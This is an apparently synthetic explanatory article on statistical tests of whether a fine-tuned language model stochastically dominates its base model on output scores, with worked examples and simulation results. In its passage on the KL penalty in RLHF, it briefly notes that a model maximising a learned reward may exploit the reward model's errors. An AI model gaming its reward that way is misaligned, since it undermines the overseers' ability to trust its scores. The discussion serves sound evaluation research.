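# Statistical testing of whether a fine-tuned model stochastically dominates its base model

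## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to dominate its base model?

Fine-tuning is further training for a language model that can already produce text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or work in a particular field such as medicine. They usually check the result by scoring some outputs from before and after fine-tuning and comparing the two averages. Stochastic dominance is a stricter comparison that requires the fine-tuned model to do at least as well as the base model it started from across the whole range of scores, including the low scores, where a few outputs can do most of the harm. The idea comes from decision theory. According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, versions of it go back to 1932, but researchers in economics, finance and statistics did not develop it seriously until 1969–1970.

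An average can hide a few severe failures, as *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves with a simple construction. For example, suppose that fine-tuning causes no degradation on 19 prompts in 20 and a degradation of 1.5 on the twentieth. The average degradation is then 0.075, which is within a limit of 0.1, even though one prompt in 20 is well above a danger threshold of 1. Something similar happens in real models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the mean, maximum and variance of toxicity all rose as a Mistral model was fine-tuned, and that some outputs were highly toxic even where the mean was only about 0.3.

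### From prompts to two score distributions

To compare the two models, a researcher draws prompts from some population, such as questions that patients have typed into a health service, and gives every prompt to both the fine-tuned model and the base model. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under test, which reinforcement learning researchers call the reference model or reference policy. Each model samples one or more outputs per prompt, and a scorer gives each output a number. The scorer can be a reward model (a network that predicts which outputs people prefer), a harm classifier, another language model acting as judge, or a human. Higher scores are always better below, so harm scores are multiplied by −1.

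A model's score distribution gives the probability of each possible score for a random output to a random prompt. The score varies with both the choice of prompt and the sampling of the output. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore writes each score as the prompt's average score plus a random remainder, and treats the prompts as a sample from a much larger unseen population. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use the same kind of comparison in training. They draw prompts, sample outputs, compute a cost for each, and ask that the trained model's costs be stochastically smaller than the reference model's. Costs run in the opposite direction from scores, since a lower cost is better.

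The score distribution pools all prompts, which limits what any dominance claim can mean. If the base model scores 3 on one prompt and 0 on another, and the fine-tuned model scores 0 on the first and 3 on the second, their score distributions are identical, even though half of the users are worse off with the fine-tuned model.

The claim also applies to only one score. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026), three judge models graded the answers of medical and general-purpose models to 200 real patient questions on a severity scale from 0 to 5. The six models had similar mean overall risk, between 1.24 and 1.43, but the kinds of risk differed. BioMistral, a medical model, had a mean severity 0.15 lower than its general-purpose counterpart for mentions of high-risk drugs and 0.20 higher for overconfident assertions. Whether one such model dominates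 another may well depend on which kind of risk the score measures.

### First- and second-order dominance

The cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(t), is the probability that a score is at or below a threshold t. The quantile function Q maps a fraction p to the lowest score t at which F(t) reaches p, so Q(0.05) is the cutoff for the worst 5% of outputs. F₁ and Q₁ denote these functions for the fine-tuned model, and F₀ and Q₀ denote them for the base model.

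The fine-tuned model has first-order dominance over the base if

F₁(t) ≤ F₀(t) for every threshold t,

or equivalently if

Q₁(p) ≥ Q₀(p) for every fraction p above 0 and up to 1.

A fine-tuned model has first-order dominance over its base model if, for every score threshold, it is no more likely than the base to score at or below that threshold. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) uses first- and second-order dominance to compare language models. It defines dominance in terms of both these probabilities and quantiles, but works mainly with quantiles because they are easier to compute with.

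First-order dominance holds exactly when every evaluator who prefers higher scores, however strongly or weakly, likes the fine-tuned model's distribution at least as much as the base model's. Wolitzky briefly proves both directions in *Comparing Risky Prospects*, a lecture for economics students. If dominance fails at some threshold, an evaluator who cares only about whether an output clears that threshold will prefer the base model. If dominance holds, replacing each of the base model's scores with the fine-tuned model's score at the same percentile never lowers a score, and the resulting scores follow the fine-tuned model's distribution. Every evaluator who prefers higher scores therefore likes that distribution at least as much.

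Second-order dominance compares areas under the CDFs instead of their heights:

∫ F₁(u) du ≤ ∫ F₀(u) du, with both integrals running from −∞ to t, for every threshold t.

The area has a concrete meaning, which Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, point out. It equals the average shortfall below t, where an output that scores above t counts as a shortfall of zero. The same paper derives the quantile form:

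∫ Q₁(u) du ≥ ∫ Q₀(u) du, with both integrals running from 0 to p, for every fraction p.

Dividing each side by p gives the average score of the worst fraction p of outputs. Under second-order dominance, the worst 1% of the fine-tuned model's outputs therefore score at least as high on average as the worst 1% of the base model's, and the same holds for every other fraction. The two forms are equivalent because the quantile integral up to p is the maximum over t of p·t minus the area up to t. Smaller areas therefore give larger quantile integrals, and a matching formula for the areas in terms of the quantile integrals gives the converse.

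Now only evaluators who prefer higher scores and are also risk-averse must agree. Their utility function is concave, which means that each further point of score is worth no more to them than the point before it. An evaluator who cares only about the average shortfall below t is one example, and the area condition holds exactly when all such evaluators, one for each t, agree. Every other risk-averse evaluator then agrees too, because any risk-averse evaluator's utility is, up to a constant, a weighted combination of aversions to these shortfalls.

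First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, because a curve that is never higher than another never has more area beneath it up to any point. Second-order dominance implies a mean at least as high, because at p = 1 the worst 100% of outputs are all the outputs. Neither implication holds in reverse.

Both definitions allow ties, so a fine-tuned model whose scores have exactly the same distribution as the base model's counts as dominating it. Strict dominance also requires a difference at some threshold. Both orders are partial. Wolitzky notes that most pairs of distributions are not ranked by either one, so if one model does not dominate another, it does not follow that the other dominates it.

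### An example on a four-level harm rubric

Microsoft's content filters use four severity levels for harmful text: safe, low, medium and high. These can be scored 3, 2, 1 and 0, so that a higher score is better. The shares below are invented and describe a base model and three fine-tuned versions of it.

| Model | High (0) | Medium (1) | Low (2) | Safe (3) | Mean score | Mean of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
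| Base | 4% | 6% | 20% | 70% | 2.56 | 0.2 |
| Model A | 2% | 5% | 18% | 75% | 2.66 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 1% | 5% | 29% | 65% | 2.58 | 0.8 |
| Model C | 5% | 3% | 7% | 85% | 2.72 | 0.0 |

Adding up the shares from the left gives the CDF, and adding up the CDF gives the areas. Because the scale has so few values, only the thresholds shown here need checking.

| Model | F(0) | F(1) | F(2) | Area up to 1 | Area up to 2 | Area up to 3 |
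|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Model A | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Model C | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Model A's CDF is below the base model's at every threshold, so it dominates at first order and therefore at second order too.

Model B produces far fewer of the worst outputs than the base model, but also fewer perfectly safe ones. Its CDF is higher than the base model's at threshold 2 (0.35 against 0.30), so an evaluator who counts only the share of safe outputs would prefer the base model. However, all three areas under Model B's CDF are smaller, so Model B dominates at second order and every risk-averse evaluator prefers it.

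Model C has the highest mean of the four, so a developer who looked only at averages would ship it. But 5% of its outputs are high severity, compared with 4% for the base model. Because of this difference, Model C fails first-order dominance over the base at threshold 0 and second-order dominance in the first area. An evaluator who wants only to avoid the worst category is risk-averse and prefers the base. The base model does not dominate Model C either, because the base model's mean is lower.

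First-order dominance depends only on how the levels are ranked, so changing their numbers without changing their order doesn't affect it. Second-order dominance also depends on the spacing between the numbers. If the rubric gave safe outputs a 4 instead of a 3, Model B's mean would be 3.23, below the base model's 3.26, and Model B would no longer dominate. This matters for harm rubrics because their levels are often little more than a ranking. Doshi declines to add severities together for that reason.

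### KL divergence and what it leaves out

Dominance compares outcomes. Developers who train language models more often watch KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the outputs themselves, whatever those outputs score. Following the definition in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), with π₁ for the fine-tuned model, π₀ for the base, x for a prompt and y for an output,

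KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) = average of log [ π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

where the average runs over outputs that the fine-tuned model produces and, for a whole evaluation, over prompts as well. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A divergence of 1 nat means that the fine-tuned model's outputs are typically about 2.7 times as probable under it as under the base model. The divergence is zero only when the two models give every output the same probability.

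In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the trainer adjusts the model to earn a high score from a reward model, minus a penalty equal to a constant β times the KL divergence from the original model, also called the reference model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this penalty on GPT-2, partly because the reward model had learned from comparisons of text close to what the original model wrote, and its scores could not be relied on for very different text. In the style tasks, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the human raters had not been asked to judge. Letting the model move further from the original raised its reward but made its writing less natural. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the main reason for the penalty, which is that a model that maximises a learned reward alone may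 exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty discourages this because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, it lowers the model's score for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference model.

None of this gives KL divergence a good or a bad direction. Imagine a single prompt with two possible outputs, one good and one bad, which the base model produces equally often. One round of fine-tuning raises the good output to 75%. Another raises the bad output to 75%. The KL divergence from the base is the same in both cases, about 0.13 nats, although the first model dominates the base and the base dominates the second. A model that merely rephrases its answers could move a long way in KL without any change in its scores at all. (Swapping the two models in the formula generally changes the number, but neither version tells better from worse.)

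Dominance is a directional comparison of the two models' outcomes, while KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model has moved from its base. KL can be estimated from the models' own probabilities without a scorer, but evidence for dominance requires scored samples. A later section examines how precise the KL estimates are.

### Four statistical terms

A sample of outputs only approximates a model's score distribution. In the example, Model A produces worst-category outputs half as often as the base model, but with 100 outputs sampled from each, Model A's sample would contain more of them about one time in seven. Statistical tests control how often such chance results lead to a wrong conclusion.

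A test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that is rejected only if the data are strong enough evidence against it. Rejecting the null is evidence for the alternative, but failing to reject it proves nothing by itself, because the sample may have been too small. For dominance, the null can be either that dominance holds or that it fails, and the next two sections discuss that choice.

The significance level, often 5%, is the maximum allowed probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis. A null hypothesis about dominance covers many possible pairs of distributions. As the textbook page *General Setting and Definitions* explains, the maximum must hold for every one of them, including the pair for which a false rejection is most likely.

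Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. It grows with the number of samples and with the distance between the truth and the null. Researchers often choose a sample size that gives 80% power to detect the smallest difference they care about. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculator for this.

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary from one sample to the next. It draws a new data set of the same size from the original data, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all. It then recomputes the result, and repeats both steps thousands of times. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, where a standard formula is enough, but allows it for more complicated estimators, which include comparisons of two whole curves.

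When each prompt has several outputs, whole prompts have to be redrawn, because outputs to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), for example, used 15 tasks with five attempts each and redrew the tasks 10,000 times, keeping all five attempts with each task. Treating the attempts as independent would typically have made the intervals about 1.5 times narrower, overstating their precision. The study also computed differences between models on the same redrawn tasks. Miller recommends this kind of pairing for comparing averages, because the same questions are usually hard for both models, so much of the noise cancels. A fine-tuned model and its base are likely to share more of these hard questions than most pairs of models.

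## How is the hypothesis of dominance tested, and what does passing the test show?

Most tests of stochastic dominance assume that it holds and look for evidence against it. For a fine-tuned model and its base, the null hypothesis is that F₁(t) ≤ F₀(t) at every threshold t, and the alternative is that F₁(t) > F₀(t) at at least one threshold. The fine-tuned model fails the test if the scored outputs give strong enough evidence of such a violation, and otherwise passes. Beare and Clarke (2022), in *Modified Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney tests of stochastic dominance*, date this line of work in economics to a 1989 paper by Daniel McFadden, who adapted the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, an older method for comparing two samples.

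### The one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

A model's sample CDF at t is the fraction of its sampled outputs that score t or lower. The test statistic D is the largest amount by which the fine-tuned model's sample CDF exceeds the base model's:

D = maximum over t of [ F̂₁(t) − F̂₀(t) ],

where the hats mark the sample versions. The test is one-sided because only thresholds where the fine-tuned model looks worse can raise D. A large improvement at one threshold doesn't offset a violation at another.

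Suppose five outputs from the fine-tuned model score 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and five from the base model score 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10. The gap between the two sample CDFs is a running total over the ten scores, from lowest to highest, that adds 0.2 for each fine-tuned score and subtracts 0.2 for each base score. The total stays at or below zero until the score of 9. All five fine-tuned outputs score 9 or lower but only four base outputs do, so the total reaches 0.2 there, and D is 0.2.

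Whether 0.2 counts as evidence against dominance depends on how often chance alone produces a gap that large. If dominance holds, this probability is highest when the two models have the same score distribution. Starting from equal distributions, raising some of the fine-tuned model's scores can produce any distribution that dominates the base. Raising scores can only lower the fine-tuned model's sample CDF, so D falls or stays the same. A critical value that limits false rejections to 5% for equal distributions therefore limits them to 5% whenever dominance holds. Statisticians call equal distributions the least favourable case, and Hodges used it for the one-sided test in the 1950s, in *The significance probability of the Smirnov two-sample test*.

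If the distributions are equal and no scores are tied, every ordering of the pooled scores is equally likely, and the probability is a matter of counting. For n outputs from each model, Cui, Li and Liu (2025), in *Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary*, give the classical result

P(D ≥ r/n) = C(2n, n − r) / C(2n, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the example, 210 of the 252 possible orderings have a gap of at least 0.2, so the observed gap is no evidence against dominance. With five outputs per model, only a gap of 0.8 or more, which has a probability of about 4%, would lead to rejection at the 5% level.

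As the samples grow, the probability approaches exp(−2x²), where x is D multiplied by √(mn/(m + n)) and m and n are the two sample sizes. For two samples of size n this is exp(−nD²). Setting it equal to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives

D = √(ln 20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.055.

This matches the exact formula, which gives a probability of 5.4% for a gap of at least 54 outputs in 1,000 and 4.9% for a gap of at least 55. With 1,000 outputs from each model, the test therefore rejects dominance at the 5% level only if, at some threshold, the share of fine-tuned outputs at or below it exceeds the base model's share by at least 5.5 percentage points.

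This calculation assumes equal sample sizes, untied scores and independent samples, and evaluations of language models often break these assumptions.

Sample sizes can differ slightly if, for example, a judge model fails to score a few outputs. Hodges found that the large-sample formula becomes much less accurate when the sizes are nearly but not exactly equal. For two very small samples of 12 observations each, adding one observation to one of them raised the formula's relative error from 9–23% to 38–180%. Cui and colleagues give an exact step-by-step count that works for any two sizes.

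Ties are unavoidable on a harm rubric with four or five levels. Bugni, Canay and Kim (2025), in *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance at Target Points*, prove that the usual critical value remains valid for such scores but is conservative, so false rejections are rarer than the stated level. For example, if two models both have the base model's shares from the earlier rubric example, a test at the nominal 5% level with 1,000 outputs from each would reject dominance only about 0.4% of the time. A conservative test also misses more real violations. Bugni and colleagues offer a refined critical value for scores with few levels, which requires more computation. They also show that tests based on two related statistics, which add up violations over all thresholds instead of taking the largest, can exceed their stated error rate when scores are tied.

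The two samples are not independent when both models answer the same prompts. Beare and Clarke show that such matched pairs invalidate the tabulated critical values of a related rank-based test, and that a bootstrap that resamples whole pairs restores validity. Pairing also invalidates the figure of 0.055, which is probably larger than necessary if pairing cancels some of the noise. A researcher can avoid the problem by giving each model a separate random set of prompts, but then loses any noise reduction from pairing.

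### Testing second-order dominance

The second-order test statistic has the same form as the first-order one but uses average shortfalls (the areas under the CDFs) instead of fractions. For each threshold, the researcher subtracts the base sample's average shortfall from the fine-tuned sample's, then takes the largest difference over all thresholds and multiplies it by the square root of the sample size.

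The critical value is harder to find when the test compares areas. The first-order test depends only on the order of the scores, so one formula works for every continuous distribution. Areas also depend on the distances between scores, so the critical value varies with the models' true score distributions, which the researcher does not know. McFadden proposed tests for first- and second-order dominance. Barrett and Donald (2003), in *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance*, extended them to every higher order and justified several ways of finding critical values by simulation and the bootstrap.

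Lee and Whang (2023) describe three of these methods in *PySDTest*, and their software package of the same name implements them in Python and Stata. The simplest pools the scores of both models, draws two new samples from the pool with replacement, and computes the statistic from them. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic tends to be when the distributions are equal, and the 95th percentile of the results is the critical value for a 5% test. A second method redraws each model's scores separately and subtracts the difference in areas in the original data, so the redrawn statistic varies around zero. The third keeps the original outputs and multiplies each one's contribution by a random number from a normal distribution.

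If dominance fails, the probability that the Barrett–Donald test rejects it approaches 1 as the samples grow. But we can't infer from this how often the test misses violations with 1,000 outputs.

### More powerful tests

Calibrating as if the distributions were equal is safe but reduces the test's power. Suppose fine-tuning has made low scores much rarer and left the upper half of the distribution unchanged. A violation in the sample could then arise by chance only in the upper half, but the critical value allows for chance violations everywhere. It is therefore higher than necessary, and real violations can go undetected. Later tests are designed to estimate how much chance variation is possible for the two models being compared.

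Linton, Maasoumi and Whang (2003), in *Consistent Testing for Stochastic Dominance under General Sampling Schemes*, set the critical value by subsampling. Their test recomputes the statistic on many small subsets of the observed data, scales each result by the square root of the subset's size, and takes the critical value from the spread of the results. When dominance holds, the statistic takes much the same range of values on the subsets as on the full sample. When dominance fails, the statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, so its full-sample value is well above the subset values. The method also allows the two compared samples to depend on each other, so a researcher comparing language models can subsample prompts and keep both models' scores for each prompt together. However, the result can depend on the subsample size, and according to Lee and Whang, there is no compelling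 theory for choosing it.

Linton, Song and Whang (2010), in *An improved bootstrap test of stochastic dominance*, instead concentrate on the contact set, the thresholds where the two curves touch or nearly touch. If dominance holds, only these thresholds matter in large samples, because elsewhere the fine-tuned model is too far ahead for chance to reverse the order. Their statistic is the sum of the squared violations over all thresholds. To set the critical value, the test first marks the thresholds where the gap in the sample is close to zero. It then redraws the data many times, recentres the gap, and sums the squared violations over the marked thresholds only, or over all thresholds if none are marked. In their simulations, this gave more power than the standard bootstrap or subsampling. However, it adds another tuning choice, because the researcher has to decide how close to zero the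 gap must be for a threshold to be marked.

The newest of these tests comes from Arvanitis, McGee and Post (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood Tests for Pairwise Stochastic Dominance*, a working paper from July 2026 that covers second-order dominance only. Applied to language models, it would start from a set of prompts, each with a score from both models. The steps are:

1. Compute the difference in average shortfall at each threshold and find the local low points of the fine-tuned model's advantage. Keep those where the advantage is small or negative.
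2. Give every prompt the same weight, then look for the smallest change in the weights that would make the fine-tuned model at least as good at all of the kept thresholds. If the sample already satisfies dominance there, no change is necessary and the statistic is zero.
3. Measure the size of the change as −2 times the sum of log(n·p), where n is the number of prompts and p is each prompt's new weight.
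4. Redraw the prompts many times, recentre the differences at zero, and repeat steps 2 and 3 to obtain the critical value.

This statistic accounts for how noisy the difference is at each threshold and how strongly the differences at neighbouring thresholds are correlated, while the statistics in the two earlier tests do not. Arvanitis and colleagues show that when the curves touch at only one threshold, all three tests have the same large-sample power against small violations.

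Arvanitis and colleagues compared the tests on simulated stock returns. They modelled a stock index one month ahead, with an annual volatility of 20%, and compared it with the same index combined with a set of options. By adjusting the options, they could make the combination dominate by a small margin, dominate with the area curves touching at one, two or three thresholds, or narrowly fail to dominate at three thresholds. They drew 5,000 samples for each case, with 300, 1,000 or 3,000 pairs of values per sample, and tested at the 10% level. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each test rejected dominance with 1,000 pairs. The "no critical value" column is for a naive rule that rejects whenever the sample contains any violation.

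| True situation | No critical value | Subsampling test | Contact-set test | Empirical likelihood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance by a small margin | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Dominance, curves touch at one threshold | 50.0 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 10.0 |
| Dominance, curves touch at two thresholds | 56.6 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| Dominance, curves touch at three thresholds | 71.0 | 7.3 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
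| No dominance, violations at three thresholds | 93.5 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 38.1 |

In the first four rows every rejection is a mistake, so a valid test should reject at most 10% of the time. The naive rule rejected far more often than that. The empirical likelihood test stayed very close to 10% wherever the curves touched. The contact-set test exceeded 10% in two rows, and with 300 pairs and curves touching at two thresholds it rejected 21.2% of the time. It was also sensitive to its tuning constant. With 1,000 pairs and three touching thresholds, doubling the constant lowered false rejections to 4.1%, and halving it raised them to 30.9%.

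The last row shows power. The empirical likelihood test detected the violation most often, but missed it about six times in ten. Larger samples barely helped (35.4% with 300 pairs and 38.6% with 3,000), because the simulation made the violations smaller as the samples grew. Part of the test's advantage comes from better critical values. When Arvanitis and colleagues gave every test the correct critical value from the simulation, the detection rates with 1,000 pairs were 27.9%, 31.7% and 37.3%.

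The empirical likelihood test's advantage also depends on where the violation is. When the violation was largest at the lowest of the three thresholds, the test rejected in 59.3% of samples, compared with 24.3% for subsampling and 32.8% for the contact-set test. When it was larger at the higher thresholds, the figures were 32.5%, 24.7% and 31.0%. This is encouraging for work on harm, where low scores matter most. However, very roughly a tenth to a fifth of returns fell below even the lowest threshold, so the result is weak evidence about rare failures. The returns were also continuous, and it is unclear how far these figures apply to a harm rubric with a few levels.

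### What a pass shows

Passing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with 1,000 independent outputs per model is good evidence that the true CDFs do not violate dominance by 10 percentage points or more at any threshold. If they did, the test would reject dominance at least 97% of the time.

Passing the test shows only that the samples do not contradict dominance, and is not evidence that dominance holds. In the example with five outputs per model, the fine-tuned model passes as dominating the base model, with a gap of 0.2. The base model also passes as dominating the fine-tuned model, because the largest gap in that direction is 0.4 and rejection requires 0.8. Both claims can be true only if the two distributions are identical, but the samples are too small to contradict either one. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* (Davidson and Duclos, 2008) explains that this kind of test can contradict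 dominance or fail to contradict it, but can never establish it.

This matters most for the worst outputs. Suppose that 0.1% of the base model's outputs fall in the worst category and that fine-tuning raises this to 1%. A sample of 1,000 outputs from each model would then contain about one such output from the base model and ten from the fine-tuned model. This tenfold increase adds only 0.009 to the gap between the CDFs, about a sixth of the 0.055 that the test requires to reject dominance. If the two models are otherwise alike, the fine-tuned model still passes more than nine times in ten. If fine-tuning also improved the ordinary outputs, it passes almost every time.

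The data may well contain clear evidence of the change. If bad outputs were equally likely to come from either model, a split of ten to one or worse against the fine-tuned model would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test misses the change because it applies the same cutoff to the gap at every threshold, although sample CDFs vary much less near their ends than in the middle. A gap of 0.055 is about 2.5 standard errors where half the outputs score below the threshold, but about 12 where 1% do. The documentation for Stata's *ksmirnov* command describes the test as "not very powerful against differences in the tails of distributions". Some newer versions of the test weight each gap by its variance, which should help, but they still can't detect failures that are absent from the sample.

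Because of this weakness, a developer who requires a pass before release can be more likely to release the model with more high-severity outputs. Models B and C from the rubric example both violate first-order dominance over the base, Model B because it produces fewer safe outputs and Model C because it produces more high-severity ones. With 1,000 outputs per model, Model C passes practically every time, because its violation is only one percentage point. Model B fails about four times in ten, because its violation is five points, though in a part of the scale where sampling noise is larger.

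Whether a model passes also depends on which test the researcher uses. Arvanitis and colleagues applied the three second-order tests to all 90 ordered pairs of ten option strategies, using 457 months of returns. They expected few true cases of dominance, because each strategy gives up one kind of return for another. At the 10% level, the contact-set test failed to reject dominance in 46 pairs, the subsampling test in 29 and the empirical likelihood test in 19. The contact-set test is the least powerful of the three, so its higher count is not evidence of more dominance, and failing to reject dominance does not by itself show that it holds.

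Even specialists sometimes report more than the test supports. In an example for their software, Lee and Whang compare daily returns on the S&P 500 and Bitcoin and conclude that the S&P 500 returns dominate at second order. That may be true, but the tests they describe can only reject dominance, not confirm it. The accurate wording is "dominance not rejected", together with the sample sizes, the critical value and the largest violation observed. To write "dominance shown", a developer has to test the opposite null hypothesis, that dominance fails somewhere, and reject it.

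## Can dominance be established by rejecting non-dominance?

Under the null of non-dominance, the fine-tuned model is at least as likely as the base model to score at or below one or more thresholds. Davidson and Duclos developed tests that establish dominance by rejecting this null. The tests can establish dominance over all the levels of a rubric or over part of a continuous score's range, but Davidson and Duclos found that no sample is large enough to establish it over the whole range of a continuous score.

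An older, similar-looking design tests the null hypothesis that the two distributions are equal against the alternative of dominance. Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2018) point out in *Some indices to measure departures from stochastic order* that this amounts to assuming a new treatment can only improve on the old one. Fine-tuning can improve some outputs and worsen others, so rejecting equality does not establish dominance.

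### Two nulls on a three-level scale

Davidson and Duclos use a diagram to compare the nulls of dominance and non-dominance on a three-level scale. For a language model, the levels could be harmful, borderline and safe. All outputs are at or below the top level, so only the lower two thresholds matter. Let d₁ be the base model's share of harmful outputs minus the fine-tuned model's share, and let d₂ be the same difference for outputs that are harmful or borderline. Each evaluation is then a point with d₁ on the horizontal axis and d₂ on the vertical axis. If the point is in the upper-right quadrant, the fine-tuned model dominates in the sample.

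Rejecting dominance requires a point far outside that quadrant, while rejecting non-dominance requires one far inside it, with both differences clearly positive. The data cannot reject either null when the point lies in the L-shaped band between these regions, along the edges of the quadrant.

Suppose each model produces 2,000 outputs, 5% of the base model's outputs are harmful, and fine-tuning has cut the share of harmful or borderline outputs from 30% to 22%. The second difference is then 0.08, far more than chance would produce, so the result depends on the first difference. The data establish dominance if 2% of the fine-tuned model's outputs are harmful and refute it if 11% are. If 4.9% are harmful, the point is barely inside the quadrant, and the data neither establish nor refute dominance.

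### The minimum-t test

Kaur, Prakasa Rao and Singh (1994), in *Testing for Second-Order stochastic dominance of two distributions*, proposed a simple test of non-dominance. They designed it for second-order dominance over a fixed interval of scores, and Davidson and Duclos use the same idea at first order. At each threshold t, the researcher divides the gap between the two sample CDFs by its standard error:

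T(t) = [F̂₀(t) − F̂₁(t)] / √[ F̂₀(t)(1 − F̂₀(t))/N₀ + F̂₁(t)(1 − F̂₁(t))/N₁ ],

where N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of outputs from the base and fine-tuned models. This is an ordinary t statistic, and it is positive where the fine-tuned model looks better. The test rejects non-dominance only if the smallest of these statistics, over all thresholds, is above the usual critical value, which is 1.645 for a 5% test.

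Researchers who test many thresholds normally need a stricter critical value, because each extra threshold adds another chance of a false positive. Here they conclude that dominance holds only if the statistic exceeds 1.645 at every threshold, so an extra threshold can only make a false positive less likely. If dominance fails, it fails at some threshold, and the probability that the statistic exceeds 1.645 there is at most about 5%. The probability of wrongly concluding that dominance holds is therefore also at most about 5%, however many thresholds are tested. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test.

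The disadvantage is that the test is often very cautious. If the two CDFs touch at several thresholds, the test finds dominance only if the samples happen to favour the fine-tuned model at all of them at once. When Davidson and Duclos drew both samples from the same distribution, the test found dominance in none of their simulations.

The test also often misses some true cases of dominance. Dominance allows ties, but the test requires a clear advantage at every threshold. If fine-tuning improves only the lower half of the distribution, the CDFs coincide in the upper half, and the test will detect dominance at most 5% of the time. The researcher can limit the test to lower scores or test second-order dominance instead. Second-order dominance compares the areas under the CDFs up to each threshold, so an advantage at low scores persists at higher thresholds.

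### Reweighting and the bootstrap

Davidson and Duclos also derive a statistic from empirical likelihood, the reweighting method that Arvanitis and colleagues use for the opposite null. For each threshold, they find the smallest change in the outputs' weights that makes the two CDFs equal there. After reweighting, both models have the pooled share of low outputs, meaning those at or below the threshold. Suppose 20 of the base model's 2,000 outputs and 8 of the fine-tuned model's 2,000 are low. The pooled share is 28 in 4,000, or 0.7%, so the weight of each low output is multiplied by 0.7 for the base model and by 1.75 for the fine-tuned model. The other weights change slightly.

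The statistic is twice the drop in log-likelihood from the reweighting, and the researcher again takes the smallest value over all thresholds. Its square root (2.31 in this example) is nearly the same as the t statistic (2.28), so the likelihood statistic adds little as a test. The new weights are useful because they give the bootstrap a population to sample from. In that population, the two models' CDFs touch at one threshold and the fine-tuned model is ahead at every other. This is the case of non-dominance in which a false finding of dominance is most likely.

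The researcher draws new samples using these weights, computes the smallest statistic in each, and repeats this several hundred times. If fewer than 5% of the results exceed the statistic from the real data, the test rejects non-dominance.

Davidson and Duclos simulated two distributions that touch at one threshold in the middle of the scale, so any finding of dominance is a mistake. The table shows how often each version of the test made this mistake at the 5% level. The second sample was always somewhat smaller than the first.

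| Size of the larger sample | Minimum t, usual critical value | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 128 | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| 512 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 1,024 | 4.2% | 5.1% |

The bootstrap version also has more power. In a simulation where dominance was true, with samples of 64 and 43, the bootstrap test detected it about 14% of the time and the ordinary version only slightly more than 5% of the time. When the gaps between the curves were smaller, the ordinary version detected dominance less than 5% of the time even with 128 observations in the larger sample. Davidson and Duclos conclude that the ordinary version has very poor power in samples of up to about 500.

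These simulations provide little evidence about rare failures, because they left out the lowest and highest tenths of the scale. The distribution representing the base model had 10% of its scores in the lowest tenth. When Davidson and Duclos moved the lower limit towards the bottom of the scale, the ordinary test rejected non-dominance less and less often.

### Why no sample can establish dominance over a whole continuous scale

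Suppose the score is continuous, so no two outputs tie, and the fine-tuned model dominates in the sample, since otherwise there is no reason to reject non-dominance. The lowest score in the two samples must then come from the base model. If it came from the fine-tuned model, that model's sample CDF would be higher than the base model's at that score.

At this lowest score, one of the N base outputs is at or below the threshold and none of the fine-tuned outputs are. The two sample CDFs are therefore 1/N and 0, and the gap between them is 1/N. The fine-tuned sample adds nothing to the estimated variance, and the base sample adds

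(1/N)(1 − 1/N)/N = (N − 1)/N³.

Dividing the gap by the square root of the variance gives

T = (1/N) / √[(N − 1)/N³] = √[N/(N − 1)].

This statistic is 1.0005 with 1,000 base outputs and 1.0000005 with a million. It approaches 1 as the base sample grows, but rejection requires 1.645. Neither the size of the fine-tuned sample nor the quality of its outputs affects it. The test uses the smallest statistic over all thresholds, which cannot exceed this one, so it can never reject non-dominance. Davidson and Duclos reach the same conclusion for the empirical likelihood version, where the corresponding value is about 1.18 for samples of equal size.

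If the two models were identical and the samples equally large, the lowest score would come from the base model half the time, so finding it there is only weak evidence of dominance. The same problem occurs at the top of the scale, where the highest score must come from the fine-tuned model and the statistic just below it is again about 1.

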